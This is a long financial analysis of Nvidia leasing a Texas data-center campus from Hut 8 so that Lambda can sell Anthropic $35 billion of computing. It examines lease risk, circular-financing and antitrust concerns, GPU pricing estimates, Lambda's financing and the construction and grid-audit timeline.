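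These interests partly conflict. If Nvidia charges more for its chips, for example, it earns more as a supplier but reduces the profit of Lambda, in which it owns shares. The chip sale is probably worth far more to Nvidia than those shares. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after the direct cost of its products, so the sale could bring in $9 billion to $12 billion of gross profit. In October, investors valued all of Lambda at $14.5 billion, and Nvidia owns only part of it.

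### Why a chipmaker leases a building

Hut 8 borrowed against the rent more than a year before it could collect any, so the interest rate depended heavily on who had promised to pay the rent. Lambda would have been a much weaker tenant, because the first year's rent of $527 million is about a third of the revenue Lambda expected for 2026. Each additional percentage point of interest would have cost Hut 8's subsidiary about $43 million a year, or 8% of the first year's rent.

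Nvidia can easily afford the rent. The first full year's rent on both buildings is about $1.05 billion, and Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, or nearly $1.3 billion a day. Nvidia said in its August commentary that it helps customers secure buildings because many of them are expanding faster than their finances and credit allow.

The lease could also pay for itself through chip sales. Nvidia's gross profit from filling the building with chips once is about equal to all 15 years of rent. However, that profit is a good reason to sign the lease only if Nvidia could not have sold the same chips to someone else, and while chips are scarce, it probably could have.

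A more convincing motive for Nvidia is to keep a wide range of customers. The hyperscalers are its biggest buyers, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design rival chips. Hyperscalers bought $48.7 billion of Nvidia's data center products in the quarter to July 2026, up 13% from the previous quarter, while all other customers bought $40.3 billion, up 25%. The neoclouds in this faster-growing group need buildings with power, and a 15-year lease gives Nvidia a place to put several generations of its chips.

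Nvidia could have installed the chips itself and sold the computing directly to Anthropic, but it would then have competed with the cloud companies that buy its chips. Tom's Hardware makes this argument about DGX Cloud, Nvidia's own cloud service, which Nvidia has redirected toward internal use. Keeping the hyperscalers dependent on its GPUs was worth more to Nvidia than cloud revenue. With Lambda as the operator, Nvidia can support a new data center without becoming Anthropic's cloud provider.

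### The leases and guarantees in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's accounts support the reports that it is the tenant. As of 26 July 2026, Nvidia owed $20 billion in future rent on data center leases that it expects to "reassign" to third parties. The leases last about 15 years and start between early 2027 and January 2029 (Nvidia's fiscal years 2028 and 2029).

Hut 8's two leases also last 15 years and come to $19.6 billion. Hut 8 announced the second six days before the date of Nvidia's figures. It plans to deliver the first data halls in the third quarter of 2027 and the second quarter of 2028. Nvidia does not name the site, and its total could come from other leases, but such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

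Nvidia also had $25 billion of upcoming leases on data centers for its own research and development. Separately, it had made guarantees that it must pay only if another company defaults. By November these came to as much as $118 billion, $9.5 billion more than a quarter earlier, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

PORTS-Pike accounts for $105 billion of that total, so guarantees for other projects rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in one quarter. The Ohio guarantee takes effect in stages as the data centers become ready, and it shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Dina (2026) points out in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that it covers the value of the buildings, not the rent.

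Nvidia has since become more cautious about this kind of support. Colette Kress, its finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, told analysts in November that the company was closely examining which customers to help with financing. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) suggests that Nvidia's caution could make credit scarcer for neoclouds. If Lambda still has no lease on the Texas building, it may have to negotiate one with Nvidia on less generous terms.

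### Two other ways to support a neocloud

At Hut 8's River Bend campus in Louisiana, Fluidstack signed the lease, and Google has to pay only if Fluidstack fails to. In Texas, Nvidia owes the rent directly, even if Lambda pays Nvidia nothing or never moves in. Nvidia therefore bears more risk than Google, but it also has more control, because a tenant can usually choose who uses its space, subject to the landlord's consent.

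Hut 8's lenders treated the two arrangements as almost equally safe. The interest premiums differed by only 0.2 percentage points, and changes in the bond market may explain some of that gap, because Hut 8 sold the River Bend notes two months earlier.

Like Nvidia, Google has its own chips to promote, called TPUs, and uses its credit to secure buildings. By July 2026, it had guaranteed $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it does not own, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier, according to The Next Web.

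Nvidia had earlier supported Lambda by renting back chips it had sold to the company. Sacra's *Nvidia Rents GPUs Back From Lambda* divides the $1.5 billion contract into $1.3 billion over four years for 10,000 chips and $200 million for another 8,000. The larger part comes to about $3.70 per chip per hour. Nvidia was both the seller of the chips and the final user of the computing in that deal, whereas the final user in Texas is Anthropic.

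### Six years of computing, 15 years of rent

Suppose Anthropic's contract and the lease on one building begin on the same day. With first-year rent of $527 million and increases of 3% a year, the rent for the first six years is:

$527 million × (1.03⁶ − 1) / 0.03 = about $3.4 billion

That leaves $6.4 billion of the $9.8 billion in rent for the last nine years, after Anthropic's commitment ends. Discounted at the notes' interest rate, that $6.4 billion is worth about $3.3 billion at the start of the lease.

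Nvidia's total exposure is larger because it leases both buildings. Anthropic's contract covers $3.4 billion of the $19.6 billion in rent, about 17%, and no customer has emerged for the computing capacity in the other building.

The Energy Mag points out that the companies have not disclosed who bears the risk after Anthropic's contract ends. That depends mainly on the terms between Lambda and Nvidia.

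| Arrangement | Who owes rent in years 7 to 15 | Who bears the loss if the building is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda sublets for six years | Nvidia owes Hut 8 | Nvidia |
| Lambda sublets for 15 years | Lambda owes Nvidia, which owes Hut 8 | Lambda, or Nvidia if Lambda fails |
| Lambda takes over the lease, and Nvidia stays liable | Lambda owes Hut 8 | Lambda, or Nvidia if Lambda fails |
| Lambda takes over the lease, and Hut 8 releases Nvidia | Lambda owes Hut 8 | Lambda, or Hut 8 and its noteholders if Lambda fails |

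A six-year sublease would suit Lambda best because its building costs would end when its income from Anthropic did. A 15-year sublease at Nvidia's own rent would leave Lambda owing $629 million in the seventh year alone, more than 40% of the revenue it expected for 2026. Lambda may be much larger by then, but if it could not pay, Nvidia would still owe Hut 8 the full rent.

Nvidia's word "reassign" suggests that Lambda or another company would take over the lease. In a full takeover, the new tenant pays the landlord directly, but the Wall Street Journal reported that Lambda would pay Nvidia, which fits a sublease better. Nvidia may be using the word loosely to cover both arrangements.

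The least likely of the four arrangements is one that releases Nvidia from the lease. Hut 8 told investors that the tenant had a credit rating of AA− or higher, and the noteholders lent on that basis. They would have little reason to accept Lambda as a replacement unless a company with similar credit guaranteed the rent. Nvidia therefore probably carries most of the risk for the final nine years of the lease, either directly or by having to pay if Lambda cannot.

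Nvidia would lose the full $6.4 billion only if the building stood empty for all nine years. Because the lease is triple-net, Nvidia would also pay the taxes, insurance and upkeep while the building was empty. If it found a new tenant at 20% below the rent it owes, with the same 3% annual increases, it would lose about $1.3 billion. To avoid any loss, it would need to charge about $149 per kilowatt per month in year seven.

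Nvidia might even profit from the change of customer. Anthropic's chips would be six years old by then, and a new customer would probably want the latest generation. At the Ohio prices, refilling the building would bring Nvidia another $12 billion to $16 billion in sales. Nvidia has said it looks for sites where demand can support several generations of its equipment, so it probably expected the lease to outlast its first user.

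Nvidia would face the risk much earlier if Anthropic cancelled, which Patience reports it has the right to do. Nvidia would then have no known customer to cover any of the rent. With AI computing still scarce in late 2026, it could probably find another user, but it would have to do so before the first hall opened to avoid paying for empty space.

Companies other than Nvidia carry some of the risks in the chain. If construction runs late, the rent starts late, and Hut 8's subsidiary and its noteholders bear the cost first. Lambda and its lenders bear the risk that the chips lose value or break down early. If Anthropic defaulted in the third year, Lambda would have to find new customers for the chips while still repaying its loans. Nvidia would already have the money for the chips, unless it had given Lambda time to pay.

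### The charge of circular financing

Critics of Nvidia's investments accuse it of paying for its own sales. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nvidia gives money or credit to companies that buy its chips.
2. The support lets them buy more chips than they otherwise could.
3. Nvidia counts those purchases as revenue.
4. Nvidia's revenue therefore overstates the demand that would exist without its help, and would fall if it withdrew that help.

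Nvidia's support is easy to document. Its quarterly report lists $42.4 billion of share purchases in the six months to 26 July, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nvidia, 2026). Fortune (2026) puts Nvidia's publicised investments in leading AI labs at nearly $50 billion. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* adds up Nvidia's leases, guarantees and other commitments, and calls the company "something of a central bank" for buyers other than the tech giants.

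Some estimates of Nvidia's support are too broad. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, counts $581 billion of commitments and investments, including $101 billion of shares in AI startups and neoclouds that buy Nvidia's chips. But $279 billion of Nvidia's commitments at the time were for supplies it needs to make its products, such as memory. Tunguz also treats slower payment by customers as a form of financing. Customers were taking 60 days on average to pay Nvidia, up from 45 a quarter earlier, but Nvidia attributed the change to longer payment terms for certain investment-grade customers. Neoclouds like Lambda generally do not have investment-grade ratings.

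The support's effect on chip sales is harder to measure. Nvidia's revenue in those six months was $177.8 billion, so even if every dollar it spent on shares had been used to buy its chips, that money would account for less than a quarter of its sales. This comparison leaves out chips that customers bought with loans made possible by Nvidia's credit. The Texas lease is this kind of support, since Nvidia promises to pay rent and other investors lend the cash.

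Nvidia argued in its defence, with its August results, that demand is real and its customers' growth is "limited by compute". Kress also described the investments as low-risk. The Texas deal fits this defence better than the earlier contract in which Nvidia rented back its own chips, because Anthropic sells Claude to outside customers. Its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion by September, according to The Next Web. Nvidia has promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, but that is only about 1% of Anthropic's $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, so most of the money for Lambda will have to come from elsewhere.

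However, "somewhere else" includes investors as well as customers. Anthropic's sales did not cover its operating costs in the third quarter of 2026. Across the industry, venture capital funds much of the demand for chips. According to Fortune's report on Nvidia's data center customers (2026), Kress said that AI companies had raised more than $400 billion in venture capital in the first half of 2026 and that roughly 70% of such money goes on computing. Money from other investors does not make the financing circular, but it can stop more quickly than revenue from customers.

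The charge is therefore weak as a description of where the cash for the Texas deal comes from, but stronger as a warning about risk. If demand for AI fell sharply, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its shares in Anthropic and Lambda would lose value, and it could have to pay for Beacon Point without a subtenant. These losses would probably come together because they share a cause.

### Revenue sharing and competition law

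On 1 July 2026, Nvidia went further than leasing buildings and launched a revenue-sharing program for neoclouds. Nvidia sells chips to a neocloud and promises to rent back any capacity the neocloud cannot sell. In return, it receives part of what the chips earn. The promise makes it easier for the neocloud to borrow, since lenders know that Nvidia will pay for idle chips.

Two companies joined Nvidia's revenue-sharing programme at its launch. Sharon AI, an Australian neocloud, signed up for as many as 40,000 chips and Firmus for as many as 170,000, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026). The percentages of revenue Nvidia receives are not public. At the end of July, Nvidia had $36 billion of future commitments under its agreements with AI clouds, probably in large part for capacity it had promised to rent back.

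On 27 August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of these deals the week before. According to Reuters, Nvidia employees had warned customers that the program could attract antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia had also limited who could lease the chips and preferred that neoclouds serve several smaller AI companies instead of one large one. Some partners found these conditions too restrictive.

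Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* presents Nvidia's response as a denial. Nvidia said the model "is still in place and continues to evolve". That statement leaves open whether Nvidia had paused individual deals, so it does not contradict the Journal's report.

US antitrust law allows a company to be dominant and to help customers pay for its products. Problems can arise if the company uses its dominance to shut out competitors, for example by supplying or financing customers only if they avoid rival products. Nvidia's right to approve a neocloud's customers raises a further concern because Nvidia could use it to favour AI companies in which it owns shares.

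The Lambda deal does not appear to be part of the program. It dedicates about 350 megawatts to one very large customer, the opposite of what Nvidia reportedly wanted from its partners, and no report mentions Nvidia taking a share of Lambda's revenue. But the lease could give Nvidia similar power outside the program. As the tenant of the whole campus, Nvidia can refuse to sublet to a company that would install other chips. The Ohio contract goes further by restricting the campus to Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions, under 20-year leases.

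The Texas campus alone looks like weak evidence that Nvidia is shutting out competitors. Anthropic also buys computing that runs on Amazon's and Google's chips, and Google is securing data centers in much the same way. A regulator would have more reason to examine all of Nvidia's leases, guarantees and investments together, especially if they covered a large share of the sites with available power. As of 28 August, no regulator had opened an inquiry into the revenue-sharing program.

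## Working out what $35 billion buys

The $35 billion covers six years' use of a building, its electricity and perhaps 100,000 GPUs. Expressing the price per megawatt-year or per GPU-hour makes it easier to compare with others.

### The price per megawatt

Anthropic would pay an average of $5.83 billion a year, or about $16.7 million per megawatt, if it had all 350 megawatts for the full six years. Lambda will more likely hand over the capacity one hall at a time. If the halls opened evenly over the first year and the contract still ended six years after the first hall opened, Anthropic would get 5.5 years of use on average and pay about $18.2 million per megawatt for each year of use.

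On the terms that 정 and eNCA report, Nscale charges $16.3 million. The 2% gap means little because Lambda's 350 megawatts is rounded. At 342 megawatts, Lambda's price would be $17.1 million, and at 358 it would be $16.3 million, the same as Nscale's.

The similarity suggests that Anthropic faced a fairly uniform price in August 2026, but it isn't evidence that the price was low. Anthropic negotiated both contracts at about the same time, with two sellers that depend on Nvidia for chips, so each price may have influenced the other. The amount of computing Anthropic gets per dollar could also differ between the contracts, since the two companies could install different chips.

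The comparison also depends on Nscale's 460 megawatts being IT capacity, which the reports don't specify. If it were utility capacity and the site had the same ratio as Beacon Point, only about 324 megawatts would reach the computers, and Nscale's price would be $23 million.

People often confuse a data center's IT capacity with its utility capacity. The first Beacon Point building has 352 megawatts of IT capacity but uses about 500 megawatts of utility capacity, according to Converge Digest. Dividing Anthropic's annual payment by the utility figure gives $11.7 million per megawatt, which makes Lambda look 30% cheaper than it is. Construction costs per gigawatt also depend on which measure is used. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a typical large AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power.

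Comparing contract totals is also misleading when the contracts run for different lengths of time. Anthropic's $35 billion is 3.6 times the $9.8 billion in rent that Nvidia will pay for one Beacon Point building. But the rent covers 15 years, so Anthropic will pay Lambda about nine times as much per year as Nvidia pays for the building.

### How many GPUs fit in 350 megawatts

The number of GPUs depends on which generation Lambda installs. Nvidia's current generation is Vera Rubin, and it plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028 (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

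Vera Rubin is the most likely choice for a building due to receive its first computers in the second half of 2027. The investment research firm Bernstein expects Nvidia to ship 12.1 gigawatts of Rubin equipment that year, compared with 0.2 gigawatts of the B200, a chip from the older Blackwell generation (东方财富网, *海外研选*, 2026).

A Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs, according to Nvidia. Bernstein puts its power at 220 kilowatts and assumes that such racks use 90% of a site's IT power, with the rest going to other equipment. On those figures:

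350 megawatts × 90% = 315 megawatts for GPU racks

315 megawatts / 220 kilowatts = about 1,430 racks

1,430 racks × 72 GPUs = about 103,000 GPUs

A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so 103,000 GPUs provide about 900 million GPU-hours a year. Dividing $5.83 billion by that number gives about $6.46 per GPU-hour.

The rack's power draw is adjustable. Hashrate Index lists about 190 kilowatts in an efficient setting and 230 at full performance. valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5* gives 120 to 140 kilowatts for the Blackwell racks.

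Rubin Ultra is harder to estimate because Nvidia has changed how it counts GPUs. Nvidia says its new Kyber rack connects 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, but that number appears to count individual pieces of silicon, four of which make up one Rubin Ultra package. Nvidia used to count Vera Rubin the same way and called its rack NVL144, then renamed it NVL72 without halving the hardware. If each package counts as one GPU, as in the newer method, Kyber has 144. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* puts the power of such racks at up to 600 kilowatts.

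| Generation | Power per rack | GPUs in 350 megawatts | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (GB300) | 120–140 kW | 162,000–189,000 | $3.50–$4.10 |
| Vera Rubin | 190–230 kW | 99,000–119,000 | $5.60–$6.80 |
| Rubin Ultra | 600 kW | About 76,000 | $8.80 |

A server maker's plans give a wider range for Vera Rubin. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* offers 1,152 GPUs for every five megawatts. If those five megawatts are IT capacity, Lambda could install only about 81,000 GPUs, at $8.30 per GPU-hour. If they include cooling, the calculation should use the building's 500 megawatts of utility capacity, which would support about 115,000 GPUs at $5.80 per GPU-hour.

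The cheapest GPU-hour in the table is probably the worst value. According to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, a Vera Rubin rack can do 3.5 times as many calculations per second as a Blackwell rack in FP8, a low-precision number format common in AI. Fewer Rubin racks fit in the building, but they would still give Anthropic about twice as much computing for the same $35 billion. This comparison uses peak speeds, and real work runs slower on both generations. If the contract doesn't specify the chips, its price is a poor guide to how much computing Anthropic will get.

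### Comparing the price with the rental market

Current rental prices vary so much that the contract can look cheap or expensive depending on which price is used. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists implied prices per GPU-hour for 28 November. The B300, the newest Blackwell chip, was $10.85, and the H100, a chip from 2022, was $2.95. The price of the H200, an H100 with more memory, had risen 14.7% in a week to $6.88.

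GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which tracks more than 35 providers, lists much lower prices. Its cheapest B300 costs $3.51 an hour, and its cheapest GB300, which combines the same GPU with an Nvidia CPU, costs $4.31. GPUTable includes "spot" capacity, which a provider can take back at short notice, so its lowest prices aren't a good guide to what a company would pay for tens of thousands of GPUs that it needs every day.

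Rental price measures differ even for the same chip. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of neocloud transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

If Lambda installs Vera Rubin, Anthropic's price of $6.46 is 40% below the implied price of the slower B300. Adjusted for Rubin's higher peak speed, that is equivalent to about $1.85 for a Blackwell GPU, less than the $3.06 for GPUTable's cheapest B200. Customers that commit to six years normally get a large discount, because the provider doesn't have to keep finding new customers. The discount also fits Anthropic's statement that its short-term computing is much more expensive than multi-year contracts.

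However, Anthropic will be paying this price into the 2030s. Today's rental prices reflect a chip shortage, and Nvidia plans to release at least two faster generations of chips by the end of 2028, so the price could be above the market rate by 2031 even if it is low for 2026.

### Where Anthropic's money goes

Lambda hasn't published its costs. The estimates below cover the main ones, for Vera Rubin chips running at full power in the first building.

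If Lambda paid the same rent that Nvidia pays Hut 8, the building would cost it about $570 million a year, a tenth of what it receives from Anthropic. Adding the $9.8 billion lease to the $35 billion would count the rent twice. The total, $44.8 billion, is similar to the value of the Nscale contract only by coincidence.

**Electricity.** Bernstein assumes that cooling and other overheads add 15% to the power used by the computers, so 350 megawatts of IT capacity would draw about 400 megawatts in total, or 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to what industrial users in Texas have paid in recent years, the annual bill would be about $250 million. Bernstein uses 15 cents, which it considers relatively high, and the bill would then be about $530 million.

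In October 2026, Bernstein estimated that a Vera Rubin rack costs $7.52 million. The GPUs account for $3.96 million, the networking equipment for $1.17 million, and memory for much of the rest. At that price, 1,430 racks would cost $10.8 billion.

In June, Bernstein estimated $9.1 million per rack, which would bring the total to $13 billion. It has since lowered its forecast for the price of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to each GPU, from $48 to $30.60 per gigabyte. It has also stopped counting external storage as part of the rack. Lambda will still need storage, so its costs may have fallen by less than Bernstein's estimate did.

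*Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (Mujtaba, 2026) attributes a similar cost estimate to Foxconn, which assembles servers. But that figure and the article's annual power bill of $1.3 billion both match Bernstein's June report, so the estimate may not be independent. Nvidia's figures for its Ohio project imply $12 billion to $16 billion for 350 megawatts. A total of $12 billion is a reasonable middle estimate.

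Bernstein puts the racks for one gigawatt at $26.8 billion, but that gigawatt includes power for cooling. A site with 350 megawatts of IT capacity uses about 400 megawatts in total, so multiplying Bernstein's figure by 0.35 gives a rack cost that is too low, at $9.4 billion.

**Interest and other costs.** If Lambda borrowed the whole $12 billion at 9% and repaid it in six equal annual payments, each payment would be about $2.67 billion. The 9% is an assumption, set well above the 6.129% on Hut 8's notes because chips lose value faster than buildings and Lambda is a weaker borrower than the company renting the building. A rough allowance for taxes, insurance, repairs and staff adds $300 million a year.

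| Part of the price | Per year | Share | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building rent | $570 million | 10% | $0.63 |
| Electricity | $250 million | 4% | $0.27 |
| Taxes, insurance, repairs and staff | $300 million | 5% | $0.33 |
| Chips and networking | $2.00 billion | 34% | $2.21 |
| Interest | $670 million | 12% | $0.75 |
| Left for Lambda | $2.04 billion | 35% | $2.26 |

The $2 billion left over would be more than Lambda's expected revenue for 2026, though Lambda would still have to pay head office costs and income tax out of it. Bernstein's own model puts the cost of a Rubin GPU at $3.18 an hour, compared with $4.20 here. It assumes that the chip lasts five years, and its listed assumptions do not include interest.

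Nvidia could reduce Lambda's share considerably by charging more for the chips or the building, and Lambda has no other supplier for this project. The 35% is therefore closer to the amount the two companies can divide than to a forecast of Lambda's profit.

### What could reduce Lambda's margin

The table below changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Change | Left for Lambda per year |
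|---|---|
| No change | $2.0 billion |
| Electricity costs 15 cents instead of 7 | $1.8 billion |
| Interest is 12% instead of 9% | $1.8 billion |
| Anthropic pays for only 90% of the capacity | $1.5 billion |
| Equipment costs $16 billion instead of $12 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Chips fail after five years and earn nothing in the sixth | $1.1 billion on average |
| $16 billion of equipment, 12% interest and 90% of the capacity paid for | $0.2 billion |

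No single change in the table would make the contract unprofitable, but a few moderate ones together would leave almost nothing.

If the contract is take-or-pay, Anthropic would pay for its GPU-hours whether or not it used them, so using only 80% would raise its cost per hour used from $6.46 to $8.07. Broken or late machines would cost Lambda about $58 million a year for each percentage point of capacity lost. Lambda would need payment for roughly 65% of the capacity to cover its costs.

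Companies disagree on how long chips last. Amazon spreads the cost of its servers over five years in its accounts, while Google and CoreWeave use six, according to 东方财富网. A shorter period lowers the profit a company reports each year, but it doesn't change how much cash Lambda receives if the chips keep working until the contract ends.

The chips' value after six years could matter more. By then Lambda would have repaid the loan, and its remaining costs would be about $1.2 billion a year, mostly rent. It could cover them by renting out the GPUs at about a fifth of Anthropic's price, or $1.30 per GPU-hour. The H100, now about four years old, still rents for more than twice that. This supports what Nick Robbins, the CoreWeave executive, argued on the panel in The Information, that old chips keep earning money. But a shortage has supported the H100's price, and newer chips may do so much more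 work per watt that replacing the old ones sooner would make sense.

### How Lambda can borrow against the chips

Lambda could not pay for $12 billion of equipment from its own revenue. Asplund estimates that Lambda's annualised revenue was $760 million at the end of 2025. First-year interest on the loan would be about $1.1 billion.

Neoclouds usually solve this problem by borrowing through a subsidiary that owns the chips and has the right to the customer's payments. The customer pays into an account that the lenders control. This money first covers running costs such as rent and electricity, then interest and repayments, and the neocloud can withdraw the rest. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can seize the chips and take over the contract, but they often have limited rights to the parent company's other assets.

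Before lending, lenders compare the cash the contract will produce with the loan payments due. In the estimate above, Lambda would have $4.7 billion left each year after running costs and would owe $2.67 billion on the loan, so the contract would cover the loan payments about 1.8 times. Lambda could still pay the lenders if Anthropic's payments fell by a third.

Lenders also tend to lend less than the equipment costs, so that the borrower loses its own money first. If they lent 80%, Lambda would borrow $9.6 billion and provide $2.4 billion itself. It could get that from the share sale of up to $4 billion that it was negotiating in October. The loan would still be about five times the size of Lambda's two August loans combined.

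Those two loans relied on the credit of Nvidia and Microsoft. Robbins said money is always available for contracts with investment-grade customers, but Anthropic only listed its shares in November and made an operating loss in the third quarter. Lenders may therefore want a higher interest rate, faster repayment or a guarantee from a stronger company. No report mentions a guarantee for Lambda's chips.

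Timing is another difficulty because the loan, the chips and the building have to be ready at the same time. Lambda's finance chief, Charles Fisher, told the same panel that financing can be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem". If $12 billion of chips sat unused for three months, interest at 9% would cost Lambda about $270 million before Anthropic paid anything.

The lease deadline that Lambda reportedly missed makes borrowing harder. A contract is much weaker security for a loan if the customer can cancel it, so new lenders would probably insist that Anthropic give up its right to cancel or agree to a new deadline. Lambda may therefore need both a signed lease and Anthropic's renewed commitment before it can borrow most of the money for the chips.

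## Judging when the computing power will be available

If Hut 8 keeps to its schedule, Anthropic should get its first computing power from Beacon Point between September 2027 and October 2028, depending on which building Lambda uses. Electricity should reach the campus in the first quarter of 2027, but no room will be ready for computers by then.

### From a grid contract to a working cluster

A data center goes through five stages before a customer can use it:

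1. **Interconnection agreement.** The developer and the utility agree on how much power the site can draw, what the utility has to build and who pays for it.
2. **Energization.** The utility connects the site's substation to the grid, and the site receives power for the first time.
3. **Data hall delivery.** The builder finishes a room, tests its power and cooling, and hands it to the tenant. Engineers often run the tests with large electric heaters that stand in for the servers.
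4. **Installation and testing.** The operator brings in the racks, connects them to the cooling pipes and wires them into one network. It then runs the chips at full load to find faulty ones, because a single bad chip or cable can stop a training job that uses thousands of GPUs.
5. **First paid use.** The customer checks that the cluster performs as promised and starts paying.

Beacon Point has passed only the first stage. Hut 8's agreement with AEP Texas covers 1,000 megawatts, enough for both buildings. The last two rows of the table below are estimates. They assume that each building has six halls, that Hut 8 delivers a hall every two months, and that installation and testing take two to four months per hall.

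| Stage | First building | Second building |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnection agreement | Signed | Signed |
| Initial energization | First quarter of 2027 | No separate date |
| First data hall delivered | Third quarter of 2027 | Second quarter of 2028 |
| First paid use | September 2027 to January 2028 | June to October 2028 |
| All halls in use | July to November 2028 | April to August 2029 |

Hut 8 expects "initial energization" in early 2027, so the campus may receive only part of its 1,000 megawatts at first. Hut 8 will need that power to test electrical and cooling equipment. Claude could not run there until at least several months later.

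The first hall would give Anthropic only about 59 megawatts, a sixth of what it ordered. That is enough to run roughly 17,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, which would cost about $80 million a month at the contract's average price.

It is unclear which building Lambda will use. Nvidia reportedly leased the second building six weeks before the Lambda deal became public, so it may have had Anthropic in mind. But Anthropic is short of computing power and would presumably push for the building that will be ready sooner. Lambda could also split the order between the two.

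The second building would delay Anthropic's computing by about nine months. It might also come with newer chips, such as Rubin Ultra.

### Construction so far

In May 2026 Hut 8 began listing half the campus as "under construction", its category for sites that have a customer and where building has started. Hector Gonzales of the Coastal Watch Association, a conservation group that opposes the project, flew over the site in July. Guajardo reports in *Company planning data center in Nueces County supports Abbott’s audit* that he described it as land Hut 8 was "clearing". If Hut 8 was still clearing the land in July, it had 12 to 14 months to deliver the first hall, a short time for a building of this size.

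Hut 8's July announcement is the best source for the current dates. In it, Hut 8 said energization was on schedule. The equipment it had "procured" for the second building may have been ordered but not yet delivered. Hut 8's summary of its third-quarter results, published on 4 November, reports progress on its contracted projects but gives no dates.

On 1 December, Hut 8 announced another lease, worth $7.2 billion over 18 years, with an unnamed developer of frontier AI models. According to secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), the site already has about 200 megawatts of live grid power, but Hut 8 does not expect to finish the building work until the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months after signing the lease.

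The same filing suggests that Hut 8 has revised an older lease. Excluding the new deal, its leases were worth about $28.2 billion, up from $26.6 billion in July, although their total utility capacity appears unchanged. The revised lease could be the one for Beacon Point or River Bend, and it is unclear whether any delivery dates changed.

Insider Monkey's *Hut 8 (HUT) Has $26.6B in Leases, but Where Is the Revenue?* reports that Hut 8's first AI building is due in the second quarter of 2027. That building must be at River Bend in Louisiana, because the first hall at Beacon Point in Texas is due later. Hut 8 therefore plans to finish work at three sites within two quarters. Jacobs is managing construction at both River Bend and Beacon Point, so a delay at River Bend would be an early warning of one at Beacon Point.

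### The Texas grid audit

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. By August 2026 it was considering requests to connect about 474 gigawatts, more than five times its highest demand on record. About 90% of the new requests came from data centers. Beacon Point's one gigawatt equals a little over 1% of that record demand.

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to audit every data center in the grid connection process "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward". Abbott (2026) also told them to collect details of each project's electricity and water use, public subsidies, owners and measures to protect neighbours. Projects that do not comply cannot connect.

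The order probably covers Beacon Point, which had a signed agreement but no power yet. Guajardo reports that Hut 8's chief executive, Asher Genoot, welcomed the order and called it consistent with how the company develops its sites.

*ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) described the scale of the audit in September. ERCOT initially expected the audit to take several months but less than nine. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) later reported a firmer target. *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (The Dallas Focal, 2026), dated 7 December, reported that the results were expected that week.

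The audit also interrupted Batch Zero, ERCOT's new process for connecting users of 75 megawatts or more. ERCOT studies their requests together because each large user reduces the grid capacity left for the others. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) explains that ERCOT must place each project in one of three groups. The table lists these groups and adds what each would mean for Beacon Point.

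| ERCOT's classification | Meaning | Likely effect on Beacon Point |
|---|---|---|
| Base Load | ERCOT already has sufficient studies | Power in the first quarter of 2027 remains possible |
| Studied Load | The project needs more study in Batch Zero | Results are due on 9 April 2027, so the first quarter is probably out of reach |
| Later process | ERCOT will study the project in a future round | A much longer delay |

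ERCOT postponed its 7 August announcement of the classifications because of the audit. Beacon Point's signed agreement makes Base Load its most likely classification but does not guarantee it.

ERCOT also checks every quarter whether new large users could make the grid unstable. It expected to assess six in August and up to 17 in November. Beacon Point would probably have to be in one of those groups to receive power by March, and it would still need ERCOT's permission to connect.

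The schedule has some slack because the first hall is not due until the third quarter. If the campus got power two or three months late, Hut 8 could probably still deliver the hall on time, especially if it used generators for some of the testing. If the campus still had no power by July, the first hall would almost certainly be late.

The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is about $300 million per gigawatt, a rough upper estimate for a campus of Beacon Point's size.

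### Transmission, equipment and chips

Beacon Point is near an AEP Texas substation and across from the Lon C. Hill power station. Short connections are usually quicker to build, but drawing another gigawatt can also require work on lines and substations farther away. Hut 8 has paid in advance for the infrastructure the project needs, according to KRIS 6 News' *Hut 8 signs $9.8 billion lease for AI data center campus*. That should make a dispute over costs less likely, particularly since Abbott ordered in June that data centers pay for their own grid upgrades.

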